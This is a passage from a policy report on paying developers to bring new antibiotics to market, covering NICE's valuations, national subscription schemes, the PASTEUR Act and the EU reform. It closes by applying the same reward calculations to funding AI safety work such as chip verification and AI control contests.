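The estimates in the second table are less certain than their close agreement suggests, because the ranges within each study are wider than the differences between studies. Outterson's bounds for a payment at launch run from $1.5 billion to $4.8 billion. In his 2026 testimony, he told senators that the required size of antibiotic contracts is "well understood", and cited the 2021 paper as support. Researchers now understand fairly well why the published figures differ, but a government that chose $2.2 billion based on that paper could, by the paper's bounds, be offering less than half of what developers need.

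## What a new antibiotic is worth to the public

Cost-based estimates give the least that a developer would accept. A government also needs to know the most it should pay, which is what the drug is worth to patients and the health service. The developer of Exemplacin, the invented antibiotic described earlier, needs income worth $1.8 billion, valued at the date of approval. If the drug's benefits are worth $3 billion, any total payment between those two sums, counting sales as well as the reward, would bring it to market and leave the public better off. If the benefits are worth only $1.2 billion, the government should not offer a reward, because even the smallest sufficient payment would exceed the drug's value by $600 million.

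Woods, Kearns and Schmitt (2025), in *Assessing the Value of New Antimicrobials*, argue that governments should base the payment on value alone. If a government pays according to cost, developers have no reason to aim for useful drugs, and the money might buy more health elsewhere. Woods and colleagues consider it appropriate that value-based payment may not cover some developers' costs. A company with an approved drug should still supply it for any payment that covers production, since it can't recover its research costs by refusing. But other companies will see the loss and may not start new projects.

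### How NICE valued two antibiotics

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. In 2022 it valued two antibiotics for England's subscription scheme, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. Doctors reserve both for severe Gram-negative infections that resist other drugs.

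NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. NICE normally compares a drug's price with the QALYs that an average patient gains. A subscription has no price per patient, so the evaluators estimated the total gain for all patients in England over 20 years, with the drug's price set to zero. As NICE's *Committee discussion* explains, they valued a QALY at £20,000 because the NHS could gain about one QALY by spending that much on other care. A payment of £10 million is therefore worthwhile only if it brings at least 500 QALYs.

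Woods and her colleagues, mostly at the universities of York and Sheffield, built the model. Because the drugs' clinical trials included very few patients with the relevant kinds of resistance, the team used laboratory tests of which drugs stop the bacteria growing. They then asked five to seven experts how those results would translate into deaths and hospital stays.

The estimated gains per patient were small, from 0.02 to 0.16 QALYs in the main results. The top figure equals about two months of healthy life, worth £3,200. Most of these resistant infections still respond to an older drug, though often a toxic one such as colistin, which can damage the kidneys. Most of the benefit came from avoiding that damage. Patients who catch such infections in England also tend to be old and ill, so they have few years left to gain.

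The estimated benefit of cefiderocol to the whole population ranged from roughly 900 to 3,560 QALYs. The estimated number of patients depended on how the team inferred the site of infection from laboratory records, and on whether it assumed resistant infections would keep increasing or level off.

### What the committee added

NICE's committee chose the larger patient numbers and assumed that resistant infections would keep increasing. It also assumed that a fifth of patients could not safely take the toxic older drugs, an assumption that raised the cefiderocol estimate by at least half. Its estimates were 5,400 QALYs for cefiderocol and 3,700 for ceftazidime-avibactam.

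The committee then doubled both figures because it thought the model had missed many eligible patients. The evidence for this was better for ceftazidime-avibactam. NICE's *Ceftazidime with avibactam for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections* reports that about 1,200 people a year in England were receiving it, compared with 300 to 500 in the model. The committee considered the data on current use of cefiderocol unreliable. Doubling the number of patients may not double the benefit, because the evaluators had started with the uses where they expected the drugs to help most.

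Finally, the committee considered five kinds of benefit that extend beyond the treated patient.

| Kind of value | Meaning | Committee's view of both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | A narrowly targeted drug replaces broad ones, so fewer bacteria become resistant | None, because both drugs are broad |
| Transmission | Treatment stops the infection spreading to others | Unlikely, but uncertain |
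| Enablement | Surgery, transplants and cancer treatment can go ahead | Real, only partly in the model |
| Diversity | Doctors rely less on any one drug, which slows resistance | Real, missing from the model |
| Insurance | The drug is available if resistance becomes widespread | Real, only partly in the model |

The committee added 50% to cefiderocol's total and 20% to ceftazidime-avibactam's to account for these benefits and for growth in resistance that the model had left out. The final estimates were 16,200 and 8,880 QALYs. Woods and colleagues criticise these additions as subjective and say the model already included some of the benefits. They are defending their own work, but *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models*, by NICE, NHS England and DHSC, reports a similar concern from a later workshop. Some participants warned that diversity and insurance value overlap, so adding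 both would count some benefits twice.

NICE assigned at least 60% of the 20-year benefit to a ten-year contract. The table converts that share into money. The last column uses a figure cited by Darrow and Powers, that £10 million a year from England would correspond to about $4 billion per drug over ten years if the other G20 countries paid in proportion.

| Estimate | QALYs over 20 years | Worth per contract year | Equivalent ten-year global payment |
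|---|---|---|---|
| Cefiderocol, model | 5,400 | £6.5m | $2.6bn |
| Cefiderocol, committee | 16,200 | £19.4m | $7.8bn |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam, model | 3,700 | £4.4m | $1.8bn |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam, committee | 8,880 | £10.6m | $4.2bn |

Cefiderocol is worth well over the $4.2 billion that Outterson thinks a ten-year subscription should pay, and ceftazidime-avibactam is worth about the same, according to the committee's figures. The modelled figures for both drugs are lower than the cost of bringing them forth, so the case for paying the full reward for drugs like these depends on the committee's judgement about benefits that nobody has measured. Countries with more resistant infections than England would probably gain more, so the global figures may be too low.

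England capped its payments at £10 million a year per drug, below the value that NICE put on either drug. NICE, NHS England and DHSC note that the public could be reassured that the NHS is not overpaying, while companies could say they are not being paid the full value of their products. Both readings depend on the committee's additions to the modelled benefit. Without those additions, and with 60% of the modelled benefit assigned to the contract, both drugs are worth less than the cap.

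### Returns on a larger programme

The Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, estimated the return on a programme to bring 18 antibiotics to market over 30 years, aimed at the six bacteria that cause the most deaths. Each country would pay in proportion to the size of its economy. The United States would pay $17.9 billion, after discounting, and gain $495 billion in better health and lower hospital costs. Bonnifield and Towse (2022) repeated the calculation for Britain in *Estimating the UK's Return on Investment from an Ambitious Program* and for the European Union in *Estimating the EU's Return on Investment from an Ambitious Program*. The Center's *Estimating Japan's ROI from an Ambitious Program to Incentivize New Antibiotics* covered Japan.

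| | Return over 10 years | Return over 30 years | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6:1 | 28:1 | 383,000 |
| Japan | 6:1 | 28:1 | 270,000 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5:1 | 11:1 | 88,400 |
| European Union | 4:1 | 11:1 | 385,000 |
| World | 27:1 | 125:1 | 9.9 million |

The American return is higher than the British one mainly because the calculation assigns a higher dollar value to American health. The benefits come to about $1.3 million per life saved in the United States and $320,000 in Britain. Britain's return is lower even though it would pay less for each life saved, about $29,000 compared with $47,000 in the United States.

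At least one of the published figures for Europe is probably wrong. Benefits of $541 billion over 30 years and a return of 11:1 imply that the EU would pay about $49 billion, nearly three times the American contribution, although the EU's economy is smaller.

In the estimates for Britain, Japan, the EU and the world, only about 5% of the lives saved are saved in the first ten years. The identical share suggests that the estimates all come from one forecast, scaled to each population, so their agreement is not independent support. Because so few of the lives are saved early, nearly all the benefit depends on how common resistant infections are decades from now.

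Forecasts of the harm from antibiotic resistance differ greatly. Darrow and Powers object to the widely quoted prediction of 10 million deaths a year by 2050, because resistance has not grown as assumed. They cite a study of US veterans' hospitals in which resistance fell or stayed level between 2011 and 2020. The more recent *Lancet* forecast of 1.91 million attributable deaths is about a fifth of the 10 million figure. According to a later Center for Global Development study, reported in the trade publication Pharmaceutical Manufacturer, if resistance in the EU grew as fast as it has in some of the worst-performing countries, it would cost $187 billion a year more than if it stayed at today's rates.

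NICE's results give a rough check on the British return. The Center's figures imply that each of the 18 antibiotics would be worth about $1.6 billion to Britain. At 2022 exchange rates, cefiderocol was worth about $400 million on the committee's estimate and $130 million on the modelled one. If each of the 18 drugs were worth only as much as cefiderocol, the 30-year return would fall from 11:1 to about 3:1 on the committee's estimate and 1:1 on the modelled one. The future drugs could be more useful than cefiderocol, particularly if the older alternatives stop working, but they would have to be much more useful to return 11:1.

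### The value of holding a drug in reserve

An antibiotic may be worth more if doctors save it for an emergency. Suppose a new drug is slightly better than the older ones, so wide use would bring 500 QALYs a year, but after ten years of wide use half of the dangerous bacteria would resist it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a pandemic at the end of those ten years, in which a fully effective drug would save 200,000 QALYs.

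Using the drug widely brings 5,000 QALYs over the decade and an expected 10,000 from the possible pandemic at the end, since the drug would then be only half as effective. Holding it back brings none during the decade and an expected 20,000 at the end. Holding it back is therefore worth an extra 5,000 QALYs, or £100 million at NICE's price. If the chance of a pandemic were 5%, the two policies would be equally good, and below that doctors should use the drug at once.

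Influenza is a plausible cause of such an emergency, because bacterial pneumonia often follows the viral infection. In their slides on the value of antibiotics, Rex and Outterson cite *Investing in antibiotics to alleviate future catastrophic outcomes*, a 2019 study by Megiddo and colleagues of what an effective antibiotic would be worth in an influenza pandemic. This value depends heavily on the size of the emergency, as NICE's much smaller scenario shows.

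NICE's evaluators considered a 1% chance that a new, highly resistant infection would appear after ten years. It would affect 25 people in the first year, and cases would grow by 20% a year, for a total of about 650 patients by the end of the 20-year period. Weighting by the 1% chance reduces that to fewer than seven. Even if each patient the drug could help gained ten QALYs, keeping it in reserve would be worth only about 60 QALYs, or £1.2 million. This scenario can't justify much of the committee's 50% addition for cefiderocol, though a 1% chance of an outbreak with 50,000 patients could.

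These calculations value protection against an unlikely disaster at the disaster's cost multiplied by its probability. People who buy insurance pay more than that, and NICE's committee thought the health service should too, but it had no basis for deciding how much more. Keeping an antibiotic in reserve also requires somebody to keep making it, and a developer that earns only from sales may go out of business before the emergency comes.

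### Whether new antibiotics improve patients' outcomes

Darrow and Powers argue that governments may pay large rewards for drugs that nobody has shown to help patients more than older ones. They cite a review of antibiotics approved in the United States between 2010 and 2015, which found that none of the drugs reduced death or disability more than existing treatment in their main trials. A drug that stops bacteria growing in a laboratory may still fail in a sick patient, and some new antibiotics appear to have made outcomes worse. More than a dozen approved drugs treat MRSA infections, yet mortality from these infections has stayed the same.

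The lack of evidence partly reflects how companies test antibiotics. Most trials are designed to show non-inferiority, meaning the new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. To show that a new drug is better against resistant infections, researchers would have to give some patients a drug they expect to fail. In *Global Pull Incentives for Better Antibacterials*, Outterson and Rex (2023) reply to earlier critics that ethics requires companies to avoid such trials where possible. Both have professional ties to antibiotic development, Outterson through CARB-X and Rex as an executive at a drug developer.

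Their reply is a good reason not to treat missing evidence as proof that a drug is useless, but a government can't use it to work out how much the drug is worth. NICE filled the gap with laboratory results, the step Darrow and Powers distrust. Their objection is weaker for the part of NICE's estimate that comes from avoiding kidney damage, because the evaluators based that part on clinical data and some assumptions.

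Woods and colleagues suggest that doctors could collect better evidence after approval by routinely assigning patients at random to one of the suitable antibiotics. They doubt that this would be ethical for patients whose infections respond only to the new drug, who are also the patients with the most to gain.

### Other uses of the money

Darrow and Powers also say that supporters of rewards give too little thought to other ways of preventing illness and death. By their figures, 17 of every 18 deaths associated with infection occur in patients whose bacteria are still susceptible to standard drugs. A new antibiotic would do little for most of these patients, while vaccination, cleaner hospitals or earlier treatment might help them. In poorer countries, the same money could buy existing antibiotics for people who can't get them.

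NICE's method partly answers this objection, because a payment below £20,000 per QALY should produce more health than the NHS would lose by spending less elsewhere. But the method compares the drug with ordinary NHS care, and the best prevention programmes may cost far less per QALY. A government can't wait until prevention has failed before funding a new antibiotic, because one takes more than a decade to develop. The value of having a drug in reserve is therefore the strongest reason to fund some development alongside prevention.

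A reward could address the separate problem of access by placing conditions on the developer. Outterson and Rex note that England's contracts guarantee supply in the United Kingdom but don't explicitly cover access or careful use in other countries.

Another option is to pay non-profit developers directly. Using the O'Neill Review's inputs, investors' returns make up about $710 million of the $1.9 billion cost of a drug, and a non-profit would not have to pay them. The public would instead finance the work for more than a decade and pay for the failures. Whether this is cheaper depends on how well the non-profit chooses and drops projects compared with a company that has its own money at risk.

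### Paying more for better drugs

Many supporters of rewards would also pay more for more useful drugs. IFPMA (2025), the drug industry's international federation, wants payments to reflect how well a drug meets unmet medical need. OHE proposes a guaranteed minimum fee plus an additional payment for value. Officials would set the additional payment using a points system at first and a full economic evaluation after five years.

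England has already moved to a points system, which is cheaper to run than NICE's original method and easier for other countries to copy. Woods and colleagues object that points for novelty or unmet need may not correspond to better health. A new chemical class can earn points without helping patients more than an old one. They prefer a simple public model that estimates QALYs from expert judgements and that companies could also use to decide whether to continue a project.

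The total annual payment for the two English drugs depends heavily on which measure is used. It would be £20 million at the cap, £30 million at the committee's values and about £11 million at the modelled values.

Rex and Outterson outlined a two-tier scheme for a decade. Five outstanding antibiotics would each receive $200 million a year for ten years, and ten lesser ones would each receive $50 million a year for five years. The total is $12.5 billion, compared with $30 billion if all 15 received the higher payment. The lower payments total only $250 million per drug, which could help keep a drug on the market but would not bring forth a new one, because it is far less than any estimate of what a developer needs.

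The higher tier is also well below Outterson's later estimate of $4.2 billion. Raising it to that level, and the lower tier in proportion, would bring the total to about $26 billion, compared with $63 billion for paying $4.2 billion for each of the 15 drugs. But the saving depends on companies knowing early which tier their drug will reach. If every project had a one-in-three chance of the higher tier, the average reward for a successful drug would be only $1.75 billion, and companies would start no projects. Raising the average to $4.2 billion would require a top payment of about $10 billion and bring the total back to $63 billion.

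Companies can predict some features early, such as which bacteria a drug attacks and whether patients can take it by mouth. They learn its effect on survival or kidney damage much later, if at all. A payment that rewards only proven clinical benefit would address Darrow and Powers's objection better than a points system, but investors would therefore find it harder to rely on. Participants in the English workshops suggested as a compromise a higher cap for drugs with better evidence. This would give developers a reason to run more informative trials if the payment rose by more than the trials cost.

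## What governments have paid and how developers have responded

Few countries could pay a multibillion-dollar reward alone, and a country that pays nothing can still buy the drug once it exists. Most proposals therefore divide the reward among rich countries in proportion to the size of their economies. Of these countries, only Britain has so far paid a substantial fixed fee for new antibiotics, starting in July 2022.

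### How a global reward becomes national shares

Goh, McEnany and colleagues calculated fair shares for the G7 countries and the 27 members of the European Union in *Bridging the fair share gap for antibacterial innovation* (*eClinicalMedicine*, 2025). They used an index of biomedical research costs to adjust Outterson's (2021) best estimate of $310 million a year for ten years from 2019 to 2024 dollars, which raised it to $363 million a year. They then multiplied this by each country's share of the group's combined GDP. Britain accounts for $4.0 trillion of the group's $67.3 trillion, so its share is 6%, or about $22 million a year for each antibiotic. The low and high targets come from Outterson's lower and upper bounds.

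| | Part of combined GDP | Low target per year | Middle target | High target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.6% | $105m | $147m | $228m |
| European Union | 40.4% | $104m | $147m | $227m |
| – Germany | 8.7% | $22m | $32m | $49m |
| – France | 6.2% | $16m | $23m | $35m |
| – Italy | 5.1% | $13m | $19m | $29m |
| Japan | 9.3% | $24m | $34m | $52m |
| United Kingdom | 6.0% | $15m | $22m | $34m |
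| Canada | 3.7% | $9m | $13m | $21m |
| Whole group | 100% | $258m | $363m | $562m |

These are targets for the developer's total revenue, so the government pays only what ordinary sales and grants don't cover. If the United States gave a developer $100 million for a drug's clinical trials, the US share would fall by $10 million a year for ten years.

The split depends on how one measures GDP. Goh and colleagues treat the EU and American economies as equal in size, which suggests that they adjusted for differences in local prices. IFPMA's *Revitalizing the antibiotic pipeline by implementing new R&D pull incentives* (2025) assigns half of the reward to the United States and a third to the EU, which is roughly the split at market exchange rates. It divides Outterson's $4.2 billion, the reward for a company that develops the drug from the beginning, into ten-year shares of about $2.1 billion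 for the United States, $1.4 billion for the EU, $290 million for Japan, $260 million for Britain and $160 million for Canada. Europe and Japan would pay slightly less than under Goh and colleagues' middle target, even though IFPMA's total is larger.

Nobody can make a country pay its share. If the United States paid nothing and the others made up the difference, Britain's share of the middle target would rise from $22 million to $36 million a year. Each government therefore has a reason to wait and see what the others do.

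### What two antibiotics earned

Goh and colleagues used sales data from IQVIA, a health data company, to compare the targets with revenue from ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol, the two drugs that NICE valued for England. They set each drug's target in the prices of the year it reached the market. The targets were $283 million a year from 2015 for ceftazidime-avibactam and $316 million a year from 2020 for cefiderocol.

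Ceftazidime-avibactam earned $20 million in its first year and $63 million in its third. It did not pass its yearly target until its seventh year, and by 2024 it was earning $336 million. Cefiderocol earned $219 million in 2024, its fifth year, and was still about $97 million short of its target.

Over ten years, ceftazidime-avibactam's sales in these countries came to about $1.9 billion, or 66% of the $2.8 billion target. The gap is wider for an investor because the money came late. At a 10% discount rate, those sales were worth about $950 million at launch, or 55% of what the target would have been worth if paid in ten equal annual installments.

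The next table adds up Goh and colleagues' yearly estimates of what each government would have had to pay to raise revenue to the middle target.

| | Ceftazidime-avibactam, 2015–2024 | Cefiderocol, 2020–2024 | Both drugs, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $244m | $288m | $4m |
| European Union | $468m | $416m | $40m |
| – Germany | $188m | $109m | $35m |
| – France | $78m | $80m | $19m |
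| – Italy | $44m | $22m | $0 |
| Japan | $260m | $144m | $54m |
| United Kingdom | $102m | $38m | $0 |
| Canada | $100m | $60m | $22m |

(Germany and France together fall further short than the EU as a whole in 2024 because high sales elsewhere, especially in Italy, offset their shortfalls.)

The payments for ceftazidime-avibactam total about $1.2 billion, less than half of the full target. Outterson (2025) points out that the United States would have paid $219 million in the first three years and only $25 million in the following seven. A large company can wait for sales to grow, but a small one may go bankrupt first, so even a guarantee that costs the government little in total could determine whether a small developer survives.

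Only Italy met the cumulative target for both drugs, probably because resistant infections are common there and doctors use more of the drugs. The United States met it for ceftazidime-avibactam. In Japan and Canada, the shortfall for ceftazidime-avibactam equalled the whole share every year, so the drug earned almost nothing in either country. These sums are upper limits because Goh and colleagues would withhold payment for any year in which the developer did not make the drug available.

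The true gaps are probably larger, because IQVIA's prices leave out confidential rebates and these two drugs sell far better than most recent antibiotics. The targets also depend on grants covering half of preclinical costs, which Goh and colleagues consider doubtful after the American cuts to research funding in 2025. Outterson co-wrote the study, which relies on his earlier estimate, so it measures how far countries are from paying that sum, not whether the sum would lead to new drugs. Goh and colleagues note that an antibiotic earning $363 million a year would rank only 230th among patented medicines by revenue.

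### The British subscription

England's first two contracts, for cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, began in mid-2022. The NHS agreed to pay up to £10 million a year for each drug over three years, with an option to extend to ten. The NHS has since opened the scheme to more antibiotics across the United Kingdom. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (Anderson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes payment bands in which England contributes between £5 million and £20 million a year. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland add amounts in proportion to their populations, bringing the maximum to £23.7 million.

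To qualify, a drug needs British approval and must work against bacteria in WHO's most urgent category. NICE then scores the drug on its effectiveness, patients' need for it, its pharmacology and its benefits to the health system. The company has to guarantee supply, promote responsible use and let independent assessors check its factories. It must also show that it is financially sound, which could be hard for a small company.

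The table compares the payments with Britain's middle target of $22 million a year and shows what each would total if the whole G7 and EU paid in proportion. It uses the exchange rates in Goh and colleagues' study.

| Payment for one drug | From the whole UK, per year | Part of the UK's middle target | Ten-year total if the G7 and EU paid in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot maximum | $12m | 57% | $2.1bn |
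| Lowest band | $7m | 35% | $1.3bn |
| Highest band | $30m | 138% | $5.0bn |

Depending on its score, an antibiotic could earn Britain's share of almost any reward that economists have proposed since 2015. For the UK as a whole to reach the middle target, England would need to pay about £15 million a year. A developer deciding whether to begin preclinical work can't know which band its drug will end up in.

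Darrow and Powers put the global equivalent of the pilot payment at about $4 billion. This is twice the figure in the table because they assume that all G20 countries contribute, including China and India, whose governments may not agree to pay.

Goh and colleagues count Britain as meeting its yearly target for ceftazidime-avibactam in 2022 and for cefiderocol in 2023. This is doubtful because, in the prices they used, the targets were $17 million and $19 million, and the pilot paid at most $12 million. Britain reaches the targets only if recorded sales are added to the subscription, but a fully delinked fee is supposed to replace sales income. From 2024 the maximum payment is enough to meet the targets without sales, but Goh and colleagues assumed that both drugs received it.

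### Other national schemes

Anderson and colleagues count 20 pull incentives in operation and another eight that governments have proposed or are developing. Most of the 20 offer developers indirect benefits, such as faster regulatory review, longer exclusivity and exemptions from price controls, rather than direct payments. *Recent advances in addressing the market failure of new antimicrobials*, a narrower review of European payment schemes, found only England's subscription and a Swedish pilot.

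**Sweden** guarantees companies yearly revenue of SEK 4 million (about €400,000) for each of five antibiotics, and pays the difference if sales fall short. In return, each company keeps stock in a Swedish warehouse and sends orders to hospitals by the next working day. The payment is meant to secure a supply of existing drugs and isn't expected to finance new ones.

**Italy** set aside up to €100 million a year from 2025 for antibiotics against multidrug-resistant bacteria. Companies can negotiate higher prices and, unlike makers of other medicines, don't have to refund part of their sales. They still have to sell doses to receive the money. Nine drugs qualified by January 2026, so the fund averages about €11 million a year for each. If a drug earns nothing else in Italy, that is well below the country's middle target of $19 million, and the average will fall as more drugs qualify.

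Germany and France have also raised prices, but revenue still depends on the volume sold, so a higher price adds little when hospitals use only a small quantity. Germany exempts reserve antibiotics from a rule that ties a new drug's price to those of existing treatments. France guarantees a minimum price, based on prices in four other countries, to antibiotics with even a minor added benefit. Goh and colleagues think these reforms may have increased revenue, but cefiderocol was still $19 million short of its target in Germany in 2024 and $12 million short in France.

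Japan and Canada have both chosen a revenue guarantee, in which the government pays the difference between a drug's sales and an agreed minimum. Japan had not publicly announced any payment under its pilot by the end of 2024, and Goh and colleagues describe the proposed sums as much smaller than the country's share of $34 million a year. Canada's public health agency has chosen five kinds of bacteria for its pilot, including the one that causes gonorrhoea, but Anderson and colleagues still class the scheme as in development. A guarantee of $13 million a year per drug would meet Canada's middle target. The government might have to pay nearly all of it, since ceftazidime-avibactam has earned almost nothing in Canada.

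### The American bill

The United States is the only country whose payments could come close to supporting a new antibiotic on their own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (2026) would have the health department offer contracts worth $75 million to $300 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Each would last ten years or until a generic copy reached the market. The largest contract is twice the American share of the middle target and more than four-fifths of the target for the G7 and EU combined. The smallest is below the American low target of $105 million.

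The government would subtract the drug's net US sales from each payment, making the contract a revenue guarantee. Until sales exceed the contract's value, each extra dollar of sales reduces the payment by a dollar, so the developer gains nothing by promoting the drug. A point system would set the contract's value according to the drug's benefits and novelty, and applicants would not have to report their research spending.

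The bill provides $6 billion, of which up to 6.5% could go to programmes that promote careful antibiotic use and track resistance. The remaining $5.6 billion would cover fewer than two of the largest contracts if the drugs sold nothing. If the contracts only topped revenue up to the American share, and the drugs sold as well as ceftazidime-avibactam, the same money would cover more than 20 contracts. The number of antibiotics Congress would buy therefore depends mostly on scoring rules that officials have yet to write.

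A company would have to apply within two years of approval. Cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam were both approved too long ago to qualify. This rule would keep the government from spending the money on drugs that have been on sale for years, but the government could still spend it on drugs already in late trials.

CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and have reintroduced it since, but that neither chamber had voted on it. The 2026 House version went to two committees in February. In June, senators from both parties introduced a companion bill with the same sums, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *The PASTEUR Act* (2026). If the bills have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors will have to start again. Mintz's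 *Health Care Policy In A Divided Government* (2026) notes that after the November elections most agreements will need votes from both parties. PASTEUR has supporters in both, but it also had them in earlier years, when it did not get a vote.

### The European law

The EU adopted a reform of its medicines law on 25 November 2026. DZIF's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) describes two measures that concern antibiotics. Member states can jointly guarantee revenue or purchases over several years through a voluntary subscription. A company that develops a priority antibiotic receives a transferable exclusivity voucher, which gives it the right to delay competition for a different medicine.

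The subscription's value depends on which governments join and how much they pay. If Germany, France and Italy joined and paid their middle targets, together they would provide $74 million a year per drug, half of the EU's share. The German researchers' network behind the DZIF statement is still asking its government to provide the money.

The voucher doesn't require a budget, which makes it easier for governments to agree to. Rzeczpospolita (2026) reported the terms of the draft in January, and the final terms may differ. The voucher would give one extra year of protection to a medicine of the company's choice, and the company could sell the voucher to another firm. The EU would issue at most five in 15 years. Companies could not use a voucher for a medicine with gross EU sales above €490 million in each of the previous four years.

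As a rough estimate under those terms, if a medicine sells €490 million a year and would lose 80% of that in its first year of generic competition, a voucher would preserve about €390 million of revenue, before production costs. An antibiotic company without such a medicine would have to sell its voucher, and the buyer would want a profit. If the company got two-thirds of the preserved revenue, it would receive €260 million. That is about a third of the EU's middle target of $147 million a year for ten years, which is worth about $900 million at launch. The developer would at least have the money soon after approval, when small companies need it most.

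As Rzeczpospolita describes the sales limit, a medicine whose sales had exceeded €490 million in only three of the four years would still qualify, and a voucher for a fast-growing medicine could be worth much more. Health systems would pay for the extra year through higher prices for that medicine, and part of their money would go to the voucher's buyer instead of the antibiotic's developer. DRIVE-AB rejected vouchers for a similar reason.

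A company starting preclinical work now could not count on a voucher, because only five would be available over 15 years and other companies might claim them all before its drug was approved.

### How developers have responded

The payments so far have gone to antibiotics that already existed. Ceftazidime-avibactam had been on sale for seven years when Britain began paying for it, and cefiderocol for about two. The payments may have made these drugs more profitable, but they can't have caused the research that produced them.

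The number of antibiotics in development has not recovered. WHO's count of agents in clinical trials fell between 2023 and 2025, and large companies have cut their antimicrobial projects by about a third since 2021. Total payments have been far below every published estimate of the reward needed, so these declines don't show that rewards fail. Several companies, including Novartis, Sanofi and AstraZeneca, also left the field between 2016 and 2019, before the British and Swedish payments began.

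Britain's subscription is too small to change many decisions about new projects. At a 10% discount rate, the highest band, $30 million a year for ten years, is worth about $180 million at launch. Based on the WHO model's inputs, a preclinical project is about ten years from launch and has roughly a 6% chance of getting there. The subscription therefore adds about $4 million to the project's expected value today, less than a third of the cost of the preclinical work alone.

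For a drug about to enter phase 3, the same subscription is worth around $80 million, because success is much more likely and launch is only three or four years away. That would cover most of the $96 million cost of a phase 3 trial in the WHO model. Any effect the British payments have had on development should be easiest to find among companies deciding whether to continue with late-stage drugs.

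The industry's AMR Action Fund invests in antibiotics in phases 2 and 3. According to Outterson's newsletter, its selection criteria favour drugs likely to qualify for the British subscription or for PASTEUR. The prospect of pull payments is thus affecting which projects receive money. Whether it has increased the total is less clear, since the fund might have invested the same money in other antibiotics. IFPMA, which launched the fund, says that such initiatives won't be enough without public rewards. That may well be true, but IFPMA represents companies that would receive the rewards.

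Payments can also affect where companies sell their drugs, much sooner than they can lead to new research. One of the five antibiotics in Sweden's scheme, an intravenous form of fosfomycin, had not been on the Swedish market before. A guarantee of €400,000 a year was apparently enough to bring in this old drug. Japan and Canada could test the effect on a larger scale by watching whether developers launch more antibiotics there once the guarantees begin.

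Since 2012, the United States has given qualifying antibiotics five more years of market exclusivity and faster review. Anderson and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence that older incentives, including broad ones not designed for antibiotics, have improved the market. This would be expected if the main problem is low sales, because a longer monopoly on a drug that few hospitals buy is worth little. These incentives don't show how developers would respond to a large cash payment.

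The record doesn't yet show whether the right reward is $1 billion, $2 billion or $4 billion. All of these estimates imply that current payments would leave most new projects unprofitable, so the shrinking pipeline is equally consistent with each. A project that a company began in response to the first British contracts would normally reach approval between 2032 and 2034. Researchers could count new preclinical projects sooner, but they would have to separate the effect of rewards from that of changes in grants, such as the American cuts in 2025.

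PASTEUR would provide a much better test. The largest American contract and Britain's highest payment band would together guarantee a developer about $330 million a year, which is within 10% of the middle target for the whole G7 and EU. If companies believed both governments would keep paying but still started few new projects over the next several years, the estimates near $1 billion would be very hard to defend.

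## Calculating a reward for AI safety from costs, odds and the number of competitors

A pull incentive could also pay for work that makes AI systems safer. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. If one of them prevents its model from causing serious harm, many of the people it protects are not its customers, so the company has less reason to pay for the work than the public has. Developers of antibiotics that hospitals keep in reserve have the same problem. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* reports that, before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures.

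The break-even formula works for any project with a known cost, chance of success and payment date. Nobody has reliable figures for these in AI safety, but we can still use invented numbers to see which unknowns matter most. Two of them are how many developers compete for the reward and what a company loses if safety work delays a release. The antibiotic models hardly include either.

### Which inputs have an AI equivalent

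An antibiotic reward pays for a drug that meets a written specification. Some AI safety goals can also be specified this way. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney thinks the best candidates are tools for verifying what people use AI chips for. One example is a device that would limit a data centre to running finished models, so nobody could train new ones there. A funder could set a maximum cost and a minimum performance, then test a prototype.

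Delaney puts AI control, limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do, somewhere in the middle. A contest could require a weak model to flag a stronger model's harmful actions with a minimum reliability and a fixed computing budget. Delaney is pessimistic about alignment, the problem of making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend, because nobody can describe a solution in enough detail to write a contest's rules.

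A reader of the essay *pulling on ai safety with money* objected that if a goal is clear enough to score automatically, AI systems may already be able to work on it by trial and error, so a reward would add little. The author replied that rewards suit goals whose end point is clear but whose method is unknown. The Center for Global Development similarly recommends pull funding when a funder knows what it needs but not who can best provide it.

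Medicines regulators decide whether an antibiotic works, but no agency has a comparable role in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who check its work from inside the company. That would give the evaluators access, but a funder would still need a pass mark and someone with the authority to apply it. The essay on pull funding describes how XPRIZE, an organisation that runs large contests, changed the rules of one contest partway through and then withheld the grand prize, although several teams had met the objective criteria. If a developer sees a one-in-five chance that judges will reject work that meets the standard, the reward has to be 25% larger.

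The cost and odds of an attempt are harder to estimate for AI safety than for antibiotics, where economists can draw on decades of clinical trials. AI safety projects don't pass through standard phases, so it is unclear what counts as one attempt. Success may also be temporary, because a method that works on this year's models can fail on next year's. A funder would have to specify which models the method must work on, and the odds of success would depend on that choice.

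Payment could come much sooner than for an antibiotic, within a few years instead of more than ten. This should make the reward smaller, but AI companies may require a higher return. If a reward of $1.6 billion would be enough on the day the work starts, a company that requires 10% a year would want $2.0 billion two years later, and a company that could double its money every year would want $6.5 billion. Delaney suggests that a funder with very profitable investments should prefer to pay later. A reader replied that this is true only if the funder expects a higher return than the competitors do.

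The last input is the income a developer would earn without the reward, which is small but positive for a new antibiotic. An AI safety measure could raise a developer's income if customers will pay more for a reliable model, or lower it if the measure makes the model slower or more likely to refuse requests. A measure that clearly raised income would need no reward.

### What is known about the developers' money

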